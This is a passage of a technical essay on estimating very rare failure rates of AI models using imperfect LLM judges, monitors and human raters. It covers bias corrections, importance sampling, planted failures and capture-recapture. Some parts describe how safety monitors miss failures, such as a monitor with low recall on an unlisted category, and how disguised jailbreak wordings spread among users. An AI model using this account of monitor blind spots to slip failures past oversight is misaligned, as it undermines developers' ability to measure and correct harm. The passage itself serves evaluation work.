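Gelman and Carpenter then used a larger set of validation data, from 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity. The results varied by more than chance would explain, so they let the error rates differ from study to study. With weak assumptions about how much the rates differ, the interval widened to between 0 and 16%. The upper end was so high because three studies were too few to rule out a very low sensitivity in Santa Clara, in which case the test would have missed most infections. A stronger assumption, that sensitivity varies only moderately,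 gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%.

The answer depends heavily on an assumption, but Gelman and Carpenter argue that pooling the studies, as the survey did, requires an even stronger one, that error rates don't vary at all. I think they are right, and the same applies to judges. A developer who takes a judge's error rates from someone else's validation study is assuming that those rates are exactly the same in the new setting.

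The other analyses don't settle the matter. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that the survey team revised its estimate to 1.2% before the population adjustment (95% interval 0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% after it (1.3% to 4.7%). *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) estimates the rate at 1.89% (interval 0.09% to 3.51%). It also points out that the population adjustment raised the count of positives from 50 to 94 before any correction for test errors, which could make the final interval too narrow. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) finds that its results agree with the revised interval, and with Gelman and Carpenter's, only if the true false-positive rate was close to the observed 0.5%.

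All of this concerned a rate of around 1%, a thousand times higher than $10^{-5}$.

### A count of zero

If the judge flags nothing, $r$ is zero and the formula becomes $-f/(s-f)$. This is negative if the calibration set contained any false alarms. If it contained none, the result is zero whether the sensitivity is 0.8 or 0.001. A calibration set therefore couldn't have corrected the zero from Lumivate's checks.

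Only the earlier upper bound, $3/(ns)$, remains, and it does depend on $s$. A count of zero also limits the false-alarm rate $f$. Since $f$ can't exceed the flagged rate, three million unflagged outputs put $f$ below one in a million, without the developer having to label any of them.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach doesn't estimate $s$ and $f$ at all. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's flagged rate on a large set of outputs. People then label a random sample of $m$ outputs from the same source, and the developer corrects the flagged rate by the judge's average error on that sample. With $C_j = 1$ for a flag and $F_j = 1$ for a real failure,

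$$\hat p = \hat r - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(C_j - F_j) = \hat r + \frac{\text{misses} - \text{false alarms}}{m}$$

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 100,000 outputs. People label a random sample of 500 and find 20 misses and 5 false alarms. The correction is (20 − 5)/500, or 3 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 12% to 15%. On average over many random samples, the estimate equals the true rate, however inaccurate the judge is.

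That average conceals a problem when failures are rare. Take a true rate of $10^{-5}$, a judge with $s = 0.8$ and $f = 10^{-4}$, and 1,000 labelled outputs. The expected number of failures in the sample is 0.01, and most samples contain no errors by the judge:

| Judge's errors in the labelled sample | Chance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $1.08 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| One false alarm | 9% | $-8.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |
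| One missed failure | 0.2% | $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$ |

None of these estimates is within a factor of ten of the true rate, even though they average $10^{-5}$ when the rarer combinations are included. Nine times out of ten, the method returns the uncorrected flagged rate.

A variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), shows how many labels would be enough. When failures are rare and the judge can label as many outputs as needed, the variance is close to $[f + (1-s)p]/m$. If people simply labelled random outputs and ignored the judge, it would be $p/m$. For a standard error of a third of the true rate at $p = 10^{-5}$, the required numbers are:

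| Method | Labels needed, $f = 0$ | Labels needed, $f = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone, no judge | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 180,000 | 9.2 million |
| The same, with the best weight on the judge | 180,000 | 850,000 |

A judge that never raises false alarms reduces the number of labels needed by four fifths, but one false alarm per 10,000 harmless outputs makes the plain method ten times worse than not using a judge.

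The last row is a refinement called PPI++, which multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat p = \bar F + \lambda\,(\hat r - \bar C)$$

Here $\bar F$ and $\bar C$ are the shares of failures and flags in the labelled sample. A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's flags. When failures are rare, the best weight is roughly the judge's precision, which is about 7% for this judge with $f = 10^{-4}$. The method then relies almost entirely on the human labels and needs about 6% fewer of them than it would without the judge.

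Labelling outputs at random is inefficient here because nearly all of them are harmless. Choosing which outputs to label can help a great deal. For example, reading every flagged output would remove the false alarms, although it wouldn't show how many failures the judge missed.

A developer might instead put known failures into the labelled sample. This breaks the plain method, which requires the sample to have the same share of failures as the outputs being measured. If the sample has 100 failures and 100 harmless outputs, a judge with $s = 0.8$ misses 20 of the failures. The correction is then 20/200, and the estimate is about 10% for a model whose true rate is $10^{-5}$. The Rogan–Gladen formula can use the same 200 labels, because it requires only the judge's error rates among failures and among harmless outputs.

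Lee and colleagues showed this difference in a simulation. They held the true rate at 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

### Comparisons at ordinary rates

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, prefer PPI++. They compared the methods' precision on simulated data, drawing the labelled sample at random from the same source as the rest of the data so that there was no mismatch between them. Each simulated dataset had 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels on average. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8. They simulated each combination 1,000 times.

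All the corrected estimates were less biased than the raw judge's, but Rogan–Gladen was still noticeably biased with only 20 labels. Its 90% intervals contained the true rate at least 90% of the time because they were very wide. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, they were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++, because the variance formula divides by $(s - f)^2$. Here $s - f$ is only 0.2, so the division multiplies the variance by 25.

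They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The quantity to estimate was how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. Two language models acted as judges, and Chen and colleagues kept the human votes for 10% of the comparisons, or 41 to 49 labels. They repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data:

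| Method | How often the 90% interval contained the true rate | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | from 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | about 90% | 27 to 30 |

An interval 96 percentage points wide contains the true rate because it covers almost every possible rate. The interval from the judge's uncorrected verdicts was reliable only when the judge's false positives and false negatives happened to cancel.

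Lee and colleagues got narrower Rogan–Gladen intervals from their own Chatbot Arena data. The intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide across six models, and 95% to 99% of them contained the true rate. In their simulations, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, and they repeated each setting 10,000 times. The corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate they tried, while intervals from the judge's uncorrected rate almost never did.

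They also asked whether using a judge gives a more precise estimate than the same human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tried did. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did. Their condition for a judge to help becomes very strict when failures are rare. For a judge with $s = 0.8$, $f$ must be below about half the true rate, so at $p = 10^{-5}$ the judge could raise at most about one false alarm per 200,000 harmless outputs.

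The rates in these comparisons are thousands of times higher than $10^{-5}$:

| Comparison | True rates tested | Lowest non-zero rate as a multiple of $10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, simulation | 0 to 100%, in steps of 5 points | 5,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, simulation | 10% to 90% | 10,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 45% to 52% | 45,000 |

Lee and colleagues included a true rate of exactly zero, and their intervals performed well there. But with their judge and sample sizes, a typical interval for that case runs from zero to about 14%, which includes the true rate but also $10^{-5}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$.

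These results may not hold at a true rate of $10^{-5}$, because the intervals rely on approximations that need at least a few errors of each kind in the calibration set. At that rate, two hundred random labels contain 0.002 failures on average. PPI++ is more precise with a random labelled sample, but here the sample would have to be enormous to be much use, so a developer will probably have to collect failures separately. Collecting them separately favours Rogan–Gladen, which then depends on an accurate value of $f$.

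### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Maximum likelihood, which appears in Chen and colleagues' comparison, estimates $p$, $s$ and $f$ together by finding the values that make the observed counts most probable. Write $n_{11}$, $n_{10}$, $n_{01}$ and $n_{00}$ for the numbers of flagged failures, missed failures, false alarms and correctly passed outputs in the human-labelled set, and $\tilde n_1$ and $\tilde n_0$ for the flagged and unflagged outputs that only the judge has labelled. The quantity to maximise is

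$$\begin{aligned}\ell ={}& n_{11}\log(ps) + n_{10}\log(p(1-s)) + n_{01}\log((1-p)f) \\ &+ n_{00}\log((1-p)(1-f)) + \tilde n_1 \log r + \tilde n_0 \log(1-r)\end{aligned}$$

with $r = sp + f(1-p)$ as before. When there are few human labels, the best-fitting $s$ and $f$ can be implausible, and they distort $p$. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, therefore restrict $s$ and $f$ to chosen ranges during the search. This is constrained maximum likelihood.

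Correct ranges add information and make the estimate more precise, but wrong ranges introduce a bias that more data cannot remove. Shen and colleagues prove this for the simplest case, in which the developer fixes $s$ and $f$ at single values. They also show that when failures are rare, nearly all of the bias comes from errors in $f$. An error in $s$ biases the estimate $p/(1-p)$ times as much as an equally large error in $f$, a ratio of about 1 to 100,000 at $p = 10^{-5}$.

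The earlier judge illustrates the effect. Suppose its true error rates are $s = 0.8$ and $f = 10^{-4}$, so that a flagged rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ corresponds to a true rate of $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$. Suppose also that the outputs labelled only by the judge vastly outnumber the rest:

| Assumption | Estimate of $p$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ fixed at 0.9 | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 11% too low |
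| $f$ fixed at $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 50% too low |
| $f$ assumed to be at most $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | at least $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | at least 50% too high |

An assumption about $f$ that is off by one false alarm in 20,000 outputs changes the answer by half.

Shen and colleagues set the range for each error rate by calculating a 75% credible interval from the human-labelled data, starting from the assumption that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The interval narrows as the number of labels grows. On average, though, a 75% interval misses the true value a quarter of the time.

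The starting assumption also works poorly when $f$ is very low. Suppose people label 200 harmless outputs and the judge flags none of them. An interval that leaves out equal probability at each end runs from about 0.07% to 1.0%. This excludes the true $f$ of 0.01%, and even the lower end is above the total flagged rate of 0.02%, so the method would attribute every flag to false alarms and estimate a failure rate of zero. A developer could avoid this by letting the range for $f$ start at zero, but then the bound would do little to separate failures from false alarms.

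The basic method gave modest gains in their experiments. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they estimated how often an older model, Alpaca-7B, gave unsafe answers, using a much larger Llama model as the judge. The mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) was around 9% lower than with the best existing methods. A second version groups the outputs by how confident the judge was and estimates the error rates separately in each group. It reduced the mean squared error by more than 30% when labels were scarce, and by up to about 23% on a dataset of toxic comments. The second version is more promising for uneven sensitivity, because it doesn't assume that the judge is equally reliable everywhere. But if the calibration set contains few failures, each group will contain even fewer.

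### Reusing one calibration set

Human labels are expensive, so a developer with a new model would like to reuse the judge's error rates measured on the old one. The Rogan–Gladen formula allows this if those rates are the same on both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the rates differ.

He compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. A language-model judge marked their responses as right or wrong. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimated differences were:

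| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a separate set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With a shared calibration set, the correction produced a much larger error than the raw judge and ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The judge was much better at marking Qwen's answers ($J$ = 0.38) than Gemma's ($J$ = 0.09). Fiedler shows that a mismatch like this causes a bias proportional to $1/J$, so the bias is largest when the judge is poor. PPI++ gave the difference the correct sign, but its interval lay entirely above the true value.

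In mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points. The judge's $J$ was higher there, and the difference in $J$ between the models could have been due to chance. The shared calibration set still gave an estimated difference of −8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends that anyone who reports a corrected rate should also report $s$, $f$ and $J$ with intervals, along with the difference in $J$ between the models compared. He treats a large difference as a warning and doesn't claim that a small one makes sharing safe. For rare failures, $J$ is too coarse even as a warning. Suppose two models both fail at a rate of $10^{-5}$ and the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 on both, but its false-positive rate is $10^{-4}$ on the old model and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ on the new one, perhaps because the new model explains its refusals at greater length. $J$ is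 0.7999 for the old model and 0.7998 for the new one, a difference that no calibration set of realistic size would detect. The flagged rate on the new model is $2.08 \times 10^{-4}$, and correcting it with the old model's error rates gives

$$\frac{2.08 \times 10^{-4} - 10^{-4}}{0.7999} \approx 1.35 \times 10^{-4}$$

The new model would appear to fail more than 13 times as often as the old one. If the false-positive rate had instead fallen to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the corrected rate would have been negative, and the developer would probably have reported it as zero.

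## Searching for failures among outputs the detector passed

A tester who doesn't trust error rates measured on an older model can have people read the new model's own outputs. Every failure is either flagged or unflagged, so the true rate has two parts. Write $v$ for the detector's precision and $u$ for the share of unflagged outputs that are failures:

$$p = r\,v + (1-r)\,u$$

The flagged part, $rv$, takes little work to measure. At a flagged rate of $10^{-5}$, ten million outputs produce about 100 flags, which one person can read in a day. If half of them are real failures, the flagged part is $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

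Uncertainty about the unflagged part limits how precisely we can estimate $p$. Suppose people check 10,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures. By the $3/n$ rule, $u$ could be as high as $3 \times 10^{-4}$, sixty times the flagged part. The detector's sensitivity equals $rv/p$, so it could be anywhere from 1.6% to 100%.

Finding one failure among the 10,000 would hardly narrow this down. The best estimate of $u$ would be $10^{-4}$, with a 95% interval that reaches $5.6 \times 10^{-4}$. The estimate of the true rate would be 21 times higher than if people had found none.

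To show that the unflagged part of the failure rate is below $10^{-6}$, people would have to label three million unflagged outputs without error and find no failures. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. A tester with no detector would need the same three million labels to show that the whole failure rate is below $10^{-6}$, so the detector doesn't reduce the labeling needed for this kind of bound.

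### Checking discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers have the same problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. Software selects the documents likely to be relevant, and reviewers check a random sample of the rest. Lawyers call $u$ the "elusion rate" and sensitivity "recall".

*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, a guide from ACEDS, an association of legal-search specialists, gives an invented example in which reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discarded ones. The 95% interval for the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is 0.06% to 0.81%. That means 60 to 810 missed documents and a recall of 83% to 99%. The recall range is fairly narrow because the software had already found roughly 4,000 relevant documents. If it had found only 40, the same sample would put recall between 5% and 40%. A tester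 looking for rare failures is usually closer to the second case.

Small samples can also make recall look perfect. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) considers a search that retrieves 1,000 relevant documents but misses another 3,000 among the 100,000 it discards, so its true recall is 25%. If reviewers sample 100 of the discarded documents, they have about a 5% chance of finding nothing relevant and estimating recall at 100%. Webber points out that people evaluating their own software have an incentive to check fewer documents, because each extra one might reveal a miss.

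The usual confidence intervals don't allow enough for this. Webber simulated large legal searches in which 0.3% to 11.5% of documents were relevant and reviewers checked an average of about 3,200 discarded documents. The standard 95% interval contained the true recall only 86% of the time, while the interval from a Bayesian method that allows for relevant documents missing from the sample contained it 95% of the time. The standard method put the upper limit on one team's recall at 107% when applied to a 2009 competition for legal search software. Webber found that the interval was close to its narrowest in most cases when about 80% of the labeled documents came from the discarded set.

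However, ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the retrieved documents that reviewers have already judged. If reviewers wrongly counted some of these as relevant, then $v$ is too high, and so is the estimated recall.

### Sampling by detector score

An output that scores just below the detector's cut-off is more likely to be a failure than one that scores near zero, so a tester can label more of the high-scoring unflagged outputs and correct for this afterwards. If output $i$ has a known probability $q_i$ of entering the labelled sample $S$, and there are $N$ unflagged outputs in total, the estimate is

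$$\hat u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{F_i}{q_i}$$

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It applies importance sampling to the choice of which outputs to label. If every output has some chance of selection and the labels are correct, the estimate is right on average over many samples, even when the score is poor.

Suppose a model has written ten million unflagged outputs that include 100 failures, so $u = 10^{-5}$. The tester divides 10,000 labels equally between a small band of high scores and everything else:

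| Score band | Outputs | Failures | Labels | Failures found, on average | Outputs each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 90 | 5,000 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Low | 9,900,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 1,980 |

With 10,000 labels spread evenly, the tester would expect to find 0.1 failures. With the two bands, the tester would probably find four or five and estimate $u$ at around $9 \times 10^{-6}$, which is close to the true value.

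The upper bound on $u$ gets worse, though. The tester has checked only 5,000 outputs in the low band, so up to 0.06% of that band could still be failures. This puts the bound at about $6 \times 10^{-4}$, twice what 10,000 evenly spread labels would give. To claim a smaller upper bound, the tester has to assume that low-scoring outputs fail less often than high-scoring ones. If all 100 failures scored near zero, about 95% of such audits would find none of them.

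*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube used this method to estimate the share of videos that break its rules. The best sampling density is proportional to the square root of the failure rate at each score. In the example above, failures are about 900 times as common in the high band, so the tester should sample that band 30 times as densely. About 2,300 of the 10,000 labels would then go to the high band.

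In practice, the tester must estimate these failure rates from earlier samples. If those samples contained no failures in some band, the rule would assign that band no labels, and any failures there would never be found. Uploaders may also move towards videos that the classifier scores as safe. Liu suggests defensive importance sampling, which draws between 10% and 50% of the sample from the whole population regardless of score. At 10%, no video can count for more than ten times what it would in a plain random sample.

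### Trials on content platforms

Social media companies have used audits like these for years to estimate how much harmful content their filters leave up. Meta's *Prevalence metric* page describes a basic version, in which people review a sample of the posts and photos that appeared on users' screens. Published tests of score-based sampling show clear gains, but at rates well above $10^{-5}$.

At YouTube, sampling by score more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%. But the interval was unreliable when the low-score band contained few violations. In Liu's small example with 1,000 labels, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when that band happened to contain none. In a simulation with five score bands, the usual intervals performed badly with fewer than about 100,000 labels.

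*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Pinterest runs daily. Pinterest samples items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, and a language model labels them. Across three policy areas, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone.

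Dobi and colleagues also ran simulations with 300,000 items, 10,000 labels and a violation rate of about 0.5%. Sampling by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Sampling by the fourth power of the score raised the share of violations in the sample to 20%, but a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate, which made the interval 2.9 times wider than with the plain score.

They then made the score less accurate, as might happen when a classifier gets out of date. The average error stayed below 0.3% of the true rate, but the interval widened by up to 63%. The worst score tested was still useful, averaging 0.5 for violating items and about 0.29 for the rest. The simulation didn't include a group of violations with scores near zero, which would be the most serious case for a safety test.

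The lowest rate in these trials comes from Facebook. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, estimate how many violations remain after the company has dealt with the highest-scoring content. People label about 1,000 items a day for each policy, or about 30,000 when pooled over a month. Facebook had calculated its upper limits by bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws items from the labelled sample to see how much the estimate varies. If the sample contains no violations, every redraw gives an estimate of zero, so the upper limit is also zero.

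Torabi and colleagues instead divide the scores into bands and start each band with a small imaginary number of violations. They tested this with real scores from two policies and simulated labels:

| True rate | Labels needed, score bands | Labels needed, bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | about 20,000 | more than 20,000 |
| $2.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | about 50,000 | at least 100,000 |

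The higher rate needed more labels because the failure rate varied more with the score. At the lower rate, the average interval from 30,000 labels was $4 \times 10^{-4}$ wide, larger than the rate itself. At a failure rate of $10^{-5}$, the imaginary violations would affect the estimate more than the data. With five bands, each band starts with 0.2 of an imaginary violation, so a band with 10,000 labels and no observed violations gets an estimated rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

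Other work has refined the sampling and the confidence intervals. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) updates the sampling probabilities as labels arrive, so that early finds guide later sampling. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues at Waymo, 2026) uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and addresses how to calculate its intervals when events are rare.

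A tester might also apply the relation between score and failure rate to outputs that nobody has sampled, such as those of a newer model. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* sets out what has to stay the same for this to work. For example, a tester who carries over the failure rate at each score assumes that a score of 0.3 indicates the same risk of failure on both models.

### Planting known failures

A much cheaper way to find out what a detector misses is to plant known failures among the outputs it checks and count how many it flags. If it catches $k$ of $m$ planted failures, the estimates are

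$$\hat s = \frac{k}{m} \qquad\qquad \hat p = \frac{r\,v}{\hat s}$$

Suppose the detector catches 80 of 100 planted failures. If the flagged part of the failure rate is $5 \times 10^{-6}$, the estimated true rate is $6.25 \times 10^{-6}$. The 95% interval for the sensitivity is about 71% to 87%, which puts the true rate between $5.7 \times 10^{-6}$ and $7.1 \times 10^{-6}$ if the flagged part is known exactly. A hundred planted failures seem to narrow the estimate far more than 10,000 labels on unflagged outputs, which left the true rate anywhere up to about $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

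The extra precision comes from assuming that the detector catches real failures as often as planted ones. People write the planted failures or collect them from earlier incidents, so they are likely to be kinds that people already recognise. Suppose only a tenth of the real failures resemble them, and the detector catches 80% of that tenth and none of the rest. Its sensitivity to real failures is then 8%, and the true rate is $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$, ten times the estimate. Planting 10,000 failures instead of 100 would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting this error.

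OpenAI's GPT-5.5 monitor had a recall of at least 99% on two test sets, but OpenAI estimated that its recall was under 50% on a category that the monitor's instructions left out.

A bad result from planted failures is more informative than a good one. A detector that catches only 20 of 100 known examples misses many failures of that kind, whatever else the model does.

### Comparing two detectors

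Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and later checking how many animals in a second catch have marks. This is capture–recapture, and a tester can do the same with two detectors. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of real failures that each one finds in the same outputs, and $n_{AB}$ the number that both find. The estimated total is

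$$\hat N_F = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_{AB}}$$

Suppose detector A finds 40 failures, detector B finds 30, and 24 of these are found by both. A caught 24 of B's 30, or 80%. If A also caught 80% of all failures, the estimated total is $40/0.8 = 50$. The two detectors together found 46, so about four remain undetected. By the usual approximation, the standard error of the estimated total is about 3.

This method needs few human labels. At a true failure rate of $10^{-5}$, about five million outputs would contain 50 failures. Software can run both detectors on all five million, and people only have to read the flagged outputs to remove false alarms. If half of each detector's flags are correct, people would read at most 140 outputs.

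However, the estimate is right only if A is as likely to catch the failures that B misses as the ones that B catches. Suppose a model produces 40 blunt failures and 60 subtle ones, and each detector catches 90% of the blunt ones and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, each detector finds 42 failures, about 33 of which the other also finds. The estimated total is about 53, but the real total is 100. Adding 1,000 failures that neither detector could catch would not change these counts or the estimate.

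The estimate can also be too high if A and B tend to find different failures. Suppose there are 50 blunt failures and 50 subtle ones, and A is good at finding the blunt ones while B is good at finding the subtle ones. If each finds 50 failures but only about 9 are found by both, the estimated total is 278 instead of 100. With language-model judges, overestimates are probably less common than underestimates, because similar training may give the judges similar weaknesses. For instance, all seven monitors that Karne tested were better at catching harmful requests that the model refused than ones it answered.

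Capture–recapture also works with human reviewers. One of Lumivate's two annotators marked 15 conversations as defective, the other marked 9, and 8 were marked by both. If all the marked conversations were really defective, the estimated total is $15 \times 9 / 8 \approx 17$, one more than the 16 that at least one annotator marked. But both annotators may have missed the same inconspicuous defects, so the true total is probably at least 17.

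### Mistakes by the people who label

All these methods need trusted labels, and when failures are rare, mistakes in those labels can outnumber the failures. If three of the three million unflagged outputs in the earlier example were failures, a rater who wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless outputs and misses 20% of failures would mark about 3,000 harmless outputs and, on average, 2.4 failures.

A second rater can check the 3,000 marked outputs with little extra work. If the second rater makes mistakes at the same rates as the first, and independently, about three false marks and two real failures will remain. But raters' mistakes often aren't independent. At Pinterest, experts who reviewed the labelling model's false positives usually found borderline material rather than plainly harmless content, and a second rater could easily misjudge the same borderline cases.

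A second rater who reads only the outputs the first rater marked as failures can't find the failures the first one missed. The second rater also rejects 20% of the real failures the first one found, so together the two raters have a sensitivity of 0.64. At that sensitivity, a tester who finds no failures would need about 4.7 million labels to support a bound of $10^{-6}$, instead of the three million needed with perfect sensitivity. The tester can estimate the raters' sensitivity by planting known failures among the outputs they read, but the estimate applies only to failures like the planted ones.

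Real raters can wrongly mark far more than one in 1,000 harmless outputs. Dobi and colleagues compared single reviews by trained professionals with labels from policy experts, but published error rates only relative to the single reviewer's. In one policy area, a majority vote of three language models had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than the reviewer's. Because a false-positive rate can't be negative, the reviewer must have wrongly marked at least 2.7% of the harmless items. The test items may have been harder to judge than ordinary content. At that error rate, though, 10,000 harmless outputs would receive about 270 false marks, while the expected number of real failures in a sample of that size is 0.1 at $u = 10^{-5}$.

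Taking a majority vote of three human reviewers helped somewhat. Compared with a single reviewer, it lowered the false-positive rate by 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points and raised the share of violations caught by about 3 percentage points. The three language models with low false-positive rates caught a share of violations 5 percentage points lower than the single reviewer did.

Sampling by score makes false marks more damaging because some of them carry large weights. In the earlier audit with two score bands, each label in the low band stands for 1,980 outputs, so a single false mark there adds $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to the estimate of $u$, which is twenty times the true value of $u$. A rater who wrongly marks one in 1,000 outputs would make about five such mistakes in that band, and the estimate would be near $10^{-3}$, a hundred times too high.

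Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, combines the weights with a Rogan–Gladen correction for the rater. Write $s_h$ and $f_h$ for the rater's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and $Y_i = 1$ when the rater marks output $i$:

$$\hat u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{1}{q_i}\cdot\frac{Y_i - f_h}{s_h - f_h}$$

This removes the false marks on average, but their number still varies between audits. In the example, the low band would typically contain three to seven false marks. Even if the tester knew $f_h$ exactly, that variation alone would move the estimate by about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ in either direction, which is fifty times the true value. Leipus's simulations also show that targeted sampling can reduce the variance substantially but may add bias when the classifier's error rates or cut-off are badly matched to the true rate.

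Rechecking the labels that most affect the estimate is more practical. When Pinterest's measured rate rises suddenly, the company relabels the same items and sends the violations with the most influence on the rate to experts before it accepts the increase as real. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, labelling quality and changes in what people post affect the daily rate more than sampling error does. They don't publish the rates or the size of each effect, so this may not hold at $10^{-5}$. Where labelling quality is the main problem, they recommend better instructions for the labelling model and more human checks, because a larger sample alone would not make the estimate more trustworthy.

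## How the choice of inputs changes the estimated rate

Even with perfect labels, a tester only learns how often the model fails on the inputs in the test. To see how far that can be from the failure rate in use, divide all inputs into kinds. Write $d_k$ for the share of deployment inputs that belong to kind $k$, and $p_k$ for the model's failure rate on that kind. The true rate in deployment is a weighted sum:

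$$p_{\text{dep}} = \sum_k d_k\,p_k$$

The true rate on the evaluation distribution, $p_{\text{eval}}$, is the same sum with the evaluation shares $e_k$ in place of $d_k$.

A kind of input with a tiny share can supply nearly all the failures, as in this invented example:

| Kind of input | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Contribution to $p_{\text{dep}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 99.9% | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
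| Plain requests for forbidden help | 0.1% | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| The same requests in an effective disguise | 0.0001% | 0.9 | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ |

The total failure rate is about $10^{-6}$, and 89% of it comes from disguised requests, which make up one input in a million. A test of a million inputs in these proportions has a 37% chance of containing no disguised requests. In that case, the tester would probably see no failures, because the other inputs would produce only 0.11 on average.

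### Wrong proportions, missing kinds and users who adapt

A test may contain the right kinds of input in the wrong proportions. StrongREJECT, for instance, consists entirely of harmful requests, which are a small part of real traffic. A tester who knows the real proportions can correct for this by measuring each $p_k$ separately and weighting it by $d_k$. The correction assumes that $p_k$ is the same in the test as in use, which may be false if the kinds are too broad. For example, "medical questions" would be too broad if a model handled them safely when doctors wrote them but failed when patients did.

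Other kinds of input may be missing from the test, so the tester has no data on their failure rates $p_k$, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the missing kinds make up one deployment input in 100,000, they could raise the overall failure rate by as much as $10^{-5}$, ten times the total in the table.

Users can also change their inputs in response to the model. ARC points out that users may try inputs the developer's testers never considered, and that some will search for inputs that cause failures, with more resources than the testers had. Suppose 1,000 of every million inputs come from people who want a forbidden answer, and one of the 1,000 uses a wording that gets one half the time. That wording contributes $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to the failure rate. If someone posts it online and half of the 1,000 inputs switch to it, its contribution rises to $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$, although the model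 hasn't changed. Proportions measured before the post would understate that wording's contribution by a factor of 500.

### How little has to change

In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton says the main reason to study tiny probabilities is that a change in the inputs can raise them a lot. If a share $\delta$ of the probability moves from inputs that never fail to inputs that always fail, the failure rate rises by $\delta$. Moving 0.1% of the probability can therefore raise a rate of $10^{-6}$ to about $10^{-3}$. A tenfold rise from $10^{-6}$ requires moving only nine inputs in a million, and the required shift is even smaller when failures are rarer.

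Statisticians often measure the difference between two distributions with the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$. Write $w(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ in deployment divided by its probability in the evaluation. Then

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{eval}}\left[(w(x)-1)^2\right]$$

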